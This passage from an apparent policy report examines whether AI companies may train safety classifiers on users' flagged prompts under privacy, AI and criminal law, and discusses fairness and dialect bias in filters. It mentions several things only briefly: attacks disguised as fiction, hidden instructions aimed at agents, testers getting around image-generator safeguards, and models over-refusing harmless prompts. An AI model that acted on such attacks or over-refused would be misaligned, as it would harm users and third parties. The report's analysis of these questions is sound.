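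Even perfect retraining can leak information about a deleted record to someone who sees the model before and after. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran et al., 2024) reconstructed deleted records by comparing the two versions of simple models, almost exactly for linear regression. A safety probe is also a simple model, but an attacker would need both sets of weights, which companies normally keep private. Removing many examples at once makes the attack harder.

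### The cost of retraining

Retraining a small probe is cheap enough that a company has little excuse to avoid it. Take the probe that Wu and Wei trained on a model with seven billion parameters. Most of the computing goes into running the training examples through the main model to obtain the activations. With 24,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes

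2 × 7 billion × 1,000 × 24,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 operations

One modern data-center chip could do this in about an hour. If the company has saved the activations, refitting the probe takes a few seconds. Testing the new version and choosing a threshold will probably take more work than the training.

Training a large chatbot from scratch takes far more computation. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, roughly 100 million times as many as the probe needs. No company would repeat that training for one nurse, and a regulator would probably consider it disproportionate to ask.

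Developers usually add flagged prompts late in a chatbot's training, when they teach it to refuse. If the company saved the model just before that stage, it can go back to the saved version and repeat only the later training, without the user's prompts. This costs much less than retraining from scratch, but it is still expensive and would undo any other improvements made since. The same approach works for a classifier built from a language model.

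Handling requests in batches also reduces the cost. A company that retrains its classifier every month can remove all the examples covered by that month's requests in one run, which fits the usual deadline for answering them. It should then retire the old version, because the deletion achieves little if that version stays in use for some customers.

### If the training was unlawful from the start

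If a company trained on flagged prompts without a valid legal ground, a regulator can order erasure even if no user has complained. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB also lists fines, a temporary limit on processing, and deletion of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. King and colleagues note that US regulators have already ordered three companies to delete models as well as data.

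Proportionality depends on the risk to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. An authority may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Deletion orders are therefore more realistic for small classifiers than for chatbots, although the chatbot poses the greater risk to the patient. An authority worried about leaving users unprotected could give the company time to train a lawful replacement before switching off the old classifier.

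The EDPB distinguishes three situations in which a model was trained unlawfully. In one, the model still contains personal data, and the company that trained the model also uses it. An order to delete the data would prevent the company from using the data in the model. Even without an order, if the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against the company in the balancing test.

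If another company obtains a model that contains personal data, it has to check for itself where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. A hospital that licensed a self-harm detector therefore could not ignore a published decision against the detector's developer.

If the model is truly anonymous, however, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to its operation, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The company has to prove that the model is anonymous, and an authority can still act against the training itself. This approach is logical, since running an anonymous model does not process the patient's data. But a company could break the law while training a classifier, pay a fine and keep the benefit. Authorities may be able to prevent this, because the measures the opinion lists for unlawful training include erasing the model.

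National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian rule under which nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection law.

Violating the rights to object and to erasure can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines in the EDPB's 2026 report on erasure were much smaller. A Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, reduced from €75,000 in court, for violations that included keeping data too long. The Dutch authority fined another organization €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. Neither case involved AI. An order to withdraw a classifier could matter far more to a large AI company than a fine of that size.

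## What do other laws require or forbid?

No major AI law requires a company to train on its users' flagged prompts. Safety laws in the EU and California require companies to reduce serious risks and report incidents, but let them choose their training data. Court orders can force a company to keep chats, but not to train on them. Privacy and consumer laws in several countries limit training on flagged prompts. Criminal law generally forbids a company from keeping images of child sexual abuse as training material.

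### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. It has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which includes resisting manipulated training data and inputs designed to fool the model. Providers must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

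The rules for general-purpose models matter more for AI assistants, and the EU has not postponed them. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The provider must test such a model with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

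A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. It suggests safeguards such as training the model to refuse some requests and filtering inputs and outputs. To monitor a model after release, a company can pay people who find flaws, watch public forums or analyze users' inputs in ways that preserve privacy. A company can do all of this without training on users' words.

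The code gives companies a reason to keep some prompts, because those that sign it must keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. If an assistant helped someone commit a murder, the record might include the conversation. But a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a classifier flagging the nurse's question does not qualify.

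EU lawmakers came closer to requiring an adaptive safety system in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that didn't design its system to generate such material can still violate the ban if the material is a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "correct observed or reported misuse". The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

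If users find a prompt that defeats an image filter, the provider therefore has to respond. The regulation's recitals suggest measures such as refusal training and content classification, but the provider can choose others. The recitals also say that following up on misuse must fully comply with data protection law, and the regulation leaves the GDPR's general rules in place. A company can cite the ban as evidence that its interest in safety is important, but not as permission to train on chats.

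The same European Union regulation widens the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias, so that it covers more AI systems. A company may use the data only if synthetic or anonymized data would not work, and must delete it afterwards. Lawmakers included no similar permission for safety classifiers, which makes it harder to argue that the AI Act implies one.

### California's SB 53

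California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models.

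SB 53 contains no rule about training on prompts, but a company could create a duty for itself. If it promises in its framework to retrain its classifiers whenever it observes a new attack, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. The company could keep the promise by training on synthetic versions of the attack instead of users' prompts.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

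Parties to US lawsuits must preserve evidence that might be relevant, even if they would normally delete it. This duty, often called a litigation hold, affected millions of chats after The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Zerotech Blog, *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs*, 2025). The order covered consumer chats and most developer traffic, including chats that users had deleted, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, 2025). It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI did not store.

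The order did not change whether OpenAI could train on a chat. According to Lightcap, users' training settings still applied, and OpenAI stored the preserved data separately, with a small legal and security team able to use it only to meet legal obligations. A company would need another justification to train on chats preserved under such an order. Under the GDPR, an American court order would not even provide the legal-obligation ground, which requires a duty under EU or member-state law.

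On October 9, 2025, Judge Wang lifted OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective September 26. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

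The dispute then turned from storing the logs to handing them over. In November 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, The Decoder (2025) reports, but the judge considered the privacy safeguards sufficient. In March 2026, she ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) says these predated OpenAI's filter against repeating protected books and articles. She had not yet ruled on the plaintiffs' request to penalize OpenAI.

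These orders show a further risk of long retention, although they did not single out flagged chats. A company that keeps flagged chats for two years may have to disclose some of them to its opponents in a lawsuit unrelated to safety.

### When US regulators order a company to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, as well as rules on children's privacy. Three of its settlements concerned data that companies had used to improve their products or kept for too long.

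| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | Delete those photos, and the models built with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept them indefinitely | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million |
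| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | A voice assistant kept children's recordings indefinitely and did not fully honor deletion requests | Stop using deleted recordings to improve products, and pay $25 million |

The Alexa case is the closest parallel to a permanent collection of flagged prompts. Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve speech recognition, but the FTC did not accept this as a reason to keep children's recordings indefinitely. An AI company that says its classifiers will always need more examples would be making a similar argument.

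All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could force a company to delete a classifier that protects the public. The FTC also accused each company of breaking a promise or violating the children's privacy rule. A company that clearly discloses its safety exception is in a better position, though the FTC could still consider a misleading opt-out switch deceptive.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected. Private plaintiffs make similar claims. In *Khan v. Figma*, customers accuse a design software company of changing its terms and opting them into training by default (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

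Anthropic asked users to accept new terms in 2025, but its summary left out the wider purpose for flagged chats. The FTC's warning would be most relevant if Anthropic applied that purpose to chats from before the change.

The FTC has since become less inclined to burden AI developers. In December 2025, it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service. For now, the FTC therefore seems unlikely to order a developer to delete a safety classifier, unless the case involves children or a clearly broken promise.

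### Children and Californians

The FTC's children's privacy rule covers online services directed at children under 13, and services whose operators know a particular user is under 13. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of its latest changes. They must not keep children's personal information indefinitely, and they need a written policy for when they will delete it. In the FTC's view, they also need separate consent from a parent to give a child's information to another company for AI training.

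A company can learn from a flagged message that a user is a child. If a message about self-harm includes the words "I'm 11", a reviewer who reads it knows the user's age, and the company can no longer treat the account as an adult's. The company can use the message to respond to the emergency, but adding it to a permanent training set is a different use.

California's general privacy law restricts safety work less than the GDPR does. Residents can ask a business to delete their data, but the business may refuse if it reasonably needs the data for "security and integrity". That exception covers resisting malicious or illegal actions and protecting people's physical safety, so it fits a poisoning detector much better than the GDPR's recital on network security does. The use must still be proportionate, and the business may not keep data longer than it reasonably needs for the purpose it disclosed.

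Content that Anthropic flags probably does not count as de-identified under California law. The law requires a business to commit publicly not to re-identify the data, except to test whether its de-identification method works, but Anthropic reserves the right to re-identify flagged content when it enforces its rules. OpenAI makes the commitment, unless the law requires otherwise, in its *Korea privacy policy* (2026), which also contains disclosures for US states.

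Since 2025, under the state's law, personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. That includes a chatbot that can repeat a patient's diagnosis, but probably not a classifier that outputs only a score.

### Can the ability to train make a company an eavesdropper?

California's 1967 wiretap law has become a major risk for companies that provide AI tools to other businesses. It prohibits outsiders from secretly reading or listening to certain communications, and people can claim $5,000 per violation. A company that takes part in a conversation is not an outsider, so these claims apply more readily to a call-center tool than to a consumer's direct chat with an AI company.

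In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's AI had transcribed and analyzed their calls without their consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is only a tool. The extension test requires customers to allege that the vendor used the data for its own purposes, while the capability test requires them to allege only that it could.

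In February 2025, the judge chose the capability test and let the case continue. Google's terms counted against it because they allowed Google to use the calls for its own purposes if the business customer agreed. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes the judge as saying it would be "illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it could not do.

Under this reasoning, an AI company that adds a safety exception to its business contracts could help callers argue that the company is an outsider with its own interest in the conversation, even if it never trains on a flagged call. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 10,940 conversations. If each were a separate violation involving a Californian, the claims would total $54.7 million.

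Other judges have taken a similar approach. Farley and Saladrigas report that a court in San Diego also adopted the capability test in November 2025, in *Valencia v. Invoca*. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* describes a case in which the vendor of an AI that takes pizza orders argued that nobody expects privacy for "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The court disagreed because the caller had also given her name, address and card details.

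These decisions let cases go ahead but did not find that anyone had broken the law, and some companies have won early dismissals. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a federal appeals court dismissed claims about routine website tracking because the plaintiff had not shown actual harm. That ruling makes it harder to sue in federal court but does not settle which test is right.

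In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against the call platform RingCentral. The claim relied only on the federal wiretap law, which exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and the court considered real-time AI analysis essential to RingCentral's service. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier that checks a call as it happens, but training a new classifier for other customers is less obviously part of providing the call.

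In July 2026, Google won the dismissal of *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other services. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that the court said the users had not identified any personal information the AI had accessed. The court also said the users could not seek an order against the features because they could turn them off. The second reason would not apply to a user whose chats fall under a safety exception, because the user cannot turn the exception off. But the user would still have to show that the company had flagged one of their chats, and companies often do not tell users when they do this.

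Bleicher and Landis also describe a lawsuit against Granola, whose software transcribes meetings without a visible bot. Granola's customers can opt out of training, but meeting participants without an account cannot. The patient in Ghent is in much the same position.

A new proposed class action accuses OpenAI of misleading users about outside reviewers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. California could narrow its wiretap law. In July 2026, its legislature was considering a measure to reduce the surge in litigation, according to Law360's *Data Privacy & AI Issues To Watch For The Rest Of 2026* (2026).

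### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and most of the main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The law now lists "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. A company that relies on one must still show that it needs the data, but it does not have to weigh its interest against those of the person whose data it uses.

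This change could help a company that trains a classifier to detect fraud or the grooming of children, because it removes the balancing condition for those purposes. It would help less with a classifier that blocks legal but risky questions, such as the nurse's. The company would still have to show that using the prompts is necessary, and it would need a separate exception for health data.

### Canada's findings against OpenAI

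Canadian regulators have examined training on users' chats more directly than most. On May 6, 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of an investigation of OpenAI that began in 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

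OpenAI had separated the chats from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying information before training. The regulators accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need and that, with these measures, its benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the filter could miss sensitive information and users at the time did not expect people to review their chats and use them for training. Quebec's authority found that the training setting should have been off by default.

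Removing identifying details helped OpenAI show that the training was proportionate, but did not replace consent. A safety exception could be harder to defend, because the user has refused consent and Canada's federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interests basis. The investigation did not decide whether training a safety classifier is different. Quebec's law allows a company to use personal information without consent when necessary to prevent fraud or improve "protection and security measures". A company could argue that a safety classifier is such a measure, but it is unclear whether a filter for dangerous questions would qualify.

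OpenAI disputed most of the findings but agreed to several changes, including a notice telling people who use ChatGPT without an account that OpenAI may review their chats and use them for training. The federal commissioner then considered the case conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about AI training. British Columbia and Alberta considered the changes insufficient, mainly because OpenAI had collected data from the internet without consent. Quebec left the consent and retention issues unresolved.

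The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that the federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the provincial authorities can issue orders.

Weak safeguards can also violate privacy law. In June 2026, the federal privacy commissioner found that sexual deepfakes created by the chatbot Grok broke Canadian law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). Privacy law therefore gives AI companies in Canada a reason to improve their filters, but also limits how they can do so.

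### China and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring safety training. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem with measures such as training the model further. If users break the law with the service, the provider must keep the relevant records. The rules do not require the training data to come from users' prompts. They also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user.

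Under a Chinese technical standard, providers should offer an easy way to keep inputs out of training, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. Draft rules from December 2025 for chatbots that imitate human companions generally required separate consent before training on users' conversations. "Illegal content" is a broad category in China that includes political speech, so a duty to keep records of it creates dangers for users that a poisoning detector in Europe does not.

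Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages that people had submitted to its relationship-advice apps. The apps' privacy policy mentioned the development of new services. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator decided that this wording was too vague for users to expect their messages to train a chatbot, and fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). The case resembles the dispute over "AI safety research". A safety classifier has a better purpose and does not chat with the public, but the ruling suggests that a company cannot rely on a few broad words in its privacy policy.

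In 2025, the regulator also found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to another company without their consent, and told DeepSeek to have the prompts destroyed. During the investigation, DeepSeek added a way for users to opt out of training. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks and monitor incidents, but does not require them to train on prompts.

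### Child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of children are different from other flagged content because possessing them is itself a crime in most countries. In the United States, a company that learns of such images on its service must report them to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The company does not have to search for them, but a large service that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

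The company must then preserve what it reported so that investigators can use it. The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year. It also lets companies keep the material longer, but only to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread.

The law permits a company to preserve child sexual abuse material but does not mention using it to train a detector. The protection from lawsuits and prosecution covers a company's "reporting or preservation responsibilities", according to CounselStack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B*, and does not apply to intentional misconduct. Copying the images into a training set goes beyond preserving them, so the company would be taking a serious criminal risk even if its aim was to prevent exploitation. A safer method is to compare new images with fingerprints of known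 ones, which does not require the company to keep the originals.

These duties override promises not to retain data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention.

Text prompts are easier to train on legally than images. The US federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, so a written request for such an image is not normally illegal material, and a company can generally train a text classifier on it, subject to privacy law. Canada's definition also covers some written material, so a company that uses one training set worldwide has to check other countries' laws too. When an attack succeeds, the saved record may contain an illegal image that the company's model created. The company then has to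 separate that image from the prompt before it considers any training.

Testers may also commit a crime if they get around an image generator's safeguards and produce child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that some states, such as Arkansas, make an exception for this kind of testing, but that state exceptions do not protect testers from federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow federal exception. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for similar protection for companies that act in good faith.

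A bill in Congress would give companies some protection when they remove abuse images from training data collected automatically. The bill focuses on cleaning datasets, not on testing models. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists no progress since a senator introduced the bill in July 2025.

The EU is more open to testing. According to the recitals of its July 2026 regulation, the new ban should not prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies, if national law provides a defense. A company therefore has to check the criminal law of the country where it runs the tests. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-safety organizations carry out such tests.

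Where no exception exists, a company can test the filter by giving it written requests and recording which ones it blocks, without running the image generator. The company can also check separately whether the generator can produce sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them.

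## Is it fair to the people whose prompts are used?

Training on a confirmed attack is fair to the attacker if the company removes everything from the prompt that isn't needed for the attack. It is much harder to defend training on an unreviewed prompt from a user who opted out, because most flagged users probably haven't attacked anything, and classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than others.

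### The case for learning from attacks

Suppose someone finds a way to make an assistant explain how to poison a relative. The relative may never have used the assistant and has no say in its settings. If the company cannot learn from the conversation, the next person who tries the same trick may succeed too. Like the patient in Ghent, the potential victims are third parties, but the risk to them is death rather than a loss of privacy.

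Flagging spreads the burden of contributing data unevenly. A nurse who works with dangerous drugs might contribute conversations every week, while someone who only asks for recipes will rarely contribute any. This complicates the argument that it is unfair for users who opt out to be protected by safeguards trained on other people's conversations.

Defenders can also argue that attackers should not be able to block training on their own attacks. How strong this argument is depends on who opts out. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly, and only 7% had opted out of training. If attackers opted out at the same rate, a company that honored every opt-out could still learn from about 93% of the attacks it caught. But careful attackers have more reason to opt out than most people, and they may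 be the ones with new methods. The argument therefore supports an exception to opt-outs for new attacks, but not for every flagged chat.

### Is it like spam filtering?

Email providers train spam filters on people's messages, and banks train fraud detectors on their customers' payments. Few people object to either, so defenders of training on flagged prompts can ask why AI safety should be different.

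The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators that the EDPB later replaced, accepted in *Avis 2/2006* (2006) that threats to the mail service can justify spam filtering. It was much stricter about screening messages for particular content. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Data Protection Watch Dog Outlaws E-Mail Content Screening* (2006), the working party did not consider such screening necessary for security, even if no human was involved. Providers needed their users' prior consent or a specific legal basis, such as public security, to screen messages this way.

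Some flagged prompts, such as hidden instructions aimed at an AI agent, resemble spam or viruses. But a classifier that looks for questions about poison is closer to content screening, for the same reason that it is a poor fit for the GDPR's recital on network security.

The opinion is only a rough guide, since it is twenty years old and concerned filtering, not training. Osborne Clarke's *EU data watchdogs strike blow for deliverability* explains that the working party's opinions were persuasive but not legally binding. *EU body issues opinion on email filtering* describes how this one also relied on the confidentiality of communications. An e-mail provider carries a message between two people, whereas an AI company's own model writes the reply. The company therefore has a better reason to check a prompt, though not necessarily to keep it afterwards.

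Spam filtering also gives people more control. The filter serves the recipient, who can usually check the spam folder and correct mistakes. *EU Data Protection Working Party on Email Screening* (Geist, 2006) reports that the working party wanted users to control the degree of filtering. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment often asks the customer whether it was genuine, so the label comes from the person who knows. The nurse may never learn about the flag and has no comparable way to correct it.

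Conversations also differ from spam in their content. Spammers send the same advertisement to thousands of people, so a copy reveals little about any recipient, while a conversation about a patient's kidney failure is unique and can reveal much more about the person.

### What people tell chatbots, and what they expect

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents as a group rated them more sensitive than e-mail. Yet 47% had discussed their health or wellness with ChatGPT, about 27% had used it for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance.

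A third of AI users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, according to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this result because it sells privacy products. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* warns against directly comparing the survey's figure for trust in AI companies with other studies' figures, because the questions were worded differently. One respondent in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) explained that it was easier to ask AI questions "without feeling judged".

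Many of these people do not know what happens to their chats. CyberInsider reports that 53% of respondents in the DuckDuckGo survey did not know or were unsure that companies may train on conversations. Malki and colleagues found that many users misunderstood what the training switch and the delete button do, and some thought that a model could unlearn their information afterwards. If people misunderstand the ordinary settings, few are likely to know that a flag can override them.

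Even a well-informed user cannot predict whether a prompt will be flagged, because the company alone decides what counts as suspicious and can change its criteria, as Anthropic did when it relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards. The nurse could have gotten different results by asking the same question before and after that update.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether a good purpose makes people more comfortable. Each participant rated the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. The 9,000 ratings averaged 37.6, well below the neutral 50.

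The purpose made no detectable difference to the rating, even when it was fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI. Collecting the data without informing people lowered the rating by about 4 points, leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2, and not anonymizing the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The rating was about the same whether people were informed or asked for their consent.

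These effects are small, and no scenario involved a flagged attack or a user who had refused training. People might feel differently about using a confirmed poisoner's chat. But the results give companies little reason to assume that users will accept the practice just because its purpose is safety.

### The nurse's prompt and the norms of a hospital

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting. On this view, someone can share a secret without violating privacy, or violate it by passing on a fact that many people already know. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, gives the example that many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing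 company.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum compares such cases by describing each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality). The nurse's example contains three flows.

| | Patient to nurse | Nurse to assistant | Company to reviewer and training set |
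|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient and nurse | Patient and nurse |
| Information | Illness and treatment | Name, illness and a question about a lethal dose | The same, with a label |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | To get an answer, with training switched off | Because of a flag, despite the setting |

Everyone expects the first flow in a hospital. In the second, the nurse breaks the hospital's norms by typing the patient's name, so the company did not cause the initial breach. But in the third flow, the diagnosis moves even further from the hospital, to people who have no part in the patient's care and under a condition that neither the patient nor the nurse accepted.

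Breaking a norm is not always wrong, since a new practice can be better than an old one. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* (2025) suggest judging a new practice by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political principles, and by the purposes of the setting. Hospitals exist to treat patients safely, and they learn from mistakes by discussing cases without names. The original conversation would not fit that tradition, but an edited example, such as "a clinician asks about the lethal dose of a heart drug", could.

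The theory is harder to apply to the nurse's own side of the conversation because people use the same chatbot as a search engine, a colleague and a therapist, which have very different norms. A company could argue that the norms of a search engine apply, while a user who has just described a panic attack would expect those of a therapist, and flagging the prompt doesn't resolve that disagreement.

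### Does an attacker give up the right to privacy?

Someone who tries to get a nerve-agent recipe from a chatbot might lose the right to object when the company studies the attempt, just as a burglar can hardly complain that a security camera recorded the break-in. For this argument to work, the company would have to show three things.

Anyone who claims that users forfeit a right over their flagged prompts would need to show intent, because people do not do so by accident. A poisoner, a toxicologist and a novelist can all type the same question, so the words alone often do not show what the person wanted.

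The company would also need proof that a user was an attacker. A classifier's score is only an estimate, and in the earlier example more than nine in ten flagged conversations were harmless. The company also has a conflict of interest, since it gains training data whenever it decides a user was an attacker.

Finally, the loss of privacy would have to be proportionate to the wrong. A burglar does not lose the right to keep medical records private. If an attacker mentions having depression, the company may fairly use the attack but not the diagnosis. The forfeiture would also cover only uses that help prevent similar attacks, not general improvement of the chatbot.

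Nobody can forfeit another person's rights. The patient did nothing to forfeit theirs, whatever the nurse intended, and neither did the people whose e-mails an attacked AI agent happened to read.

The forfeiture argument therefore fails for anyone a classifier flags by mistake. A better defense compares flagging to airport security, where innocent travelers accept a search for everyone's safety. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an airport search ends when the officer finds nothing, while a company can keep an unreviewed chat for two years and may train on it.

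### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Security researchers send real attacks to find weaknesses, so their prompts can be identical to a criminal's. Training on these prompts without permission also raises the question of whether the researchers should be paid. Sharma and colleagues offered testers up to $15,000 for breaking their classifiers, but a researcher whose attack ends up in a flagged chat may get nothing and could lose their account.

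Writers have a similar problem because attackers often disguise requests as fiction. A screenwriter could innocently ask for the scammer scene that Han and colleagues used as a disguised attack.

People in distress may describe an overdose or a violent thought because they want help. A classifier can help them if it leads the assistant to suggest a crisis line. But these are also the conversations people would least want strangers to read, and these users have not attacked anything.

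Researchers have measured errors more thoroughly for dialects and languages than for these groups. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check requests for images. The researchers had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects and checked that the meaning had stayed nearly the same. One openly available filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged harmless prompts at very different rates across dialects.

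| English variety | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Jamaican | 8.0% |
| Standard American | 15.6% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Chicano | 43.8% |

To test whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling, the researchers added random typos to the Standard American prompts. Typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the dialects themselves explained much of the difference.

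NSFW-T dates from 2022, and Kim and colleagues' test of it does not show how the classifiers behind ChatGPT or Claude treat dialects. They also tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts in Standard American English but missed most harmful prompts. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. One filter can therefore flag dialect speakers too often while another protects them too little.

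Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors occur because classifiers judge how a message looks instead of what it does. They tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the systems were worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

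A prompt's subject can matter as well as its language. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that 21 openly available models frequently refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups, but failed to block attacks on disabled people. Although refusing a prompt is different from flagging it, a classifier that learned the same associations could flag people for discussing their own religion.

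### How old flags shape new ones

A company that trains a new classifier on its past flags without checking them can reproduce the previous classifier's mistakes.

Suppose people send 10,000 harmless prompts, 1,000 in African American English and the rest in Standard American English. At the rates for NSFW-T, the filter would wrongly flag 324 of the African American English prompts and 1,404 of the others. African American English would make up 10% of the prompts but about 19% of the false flags.

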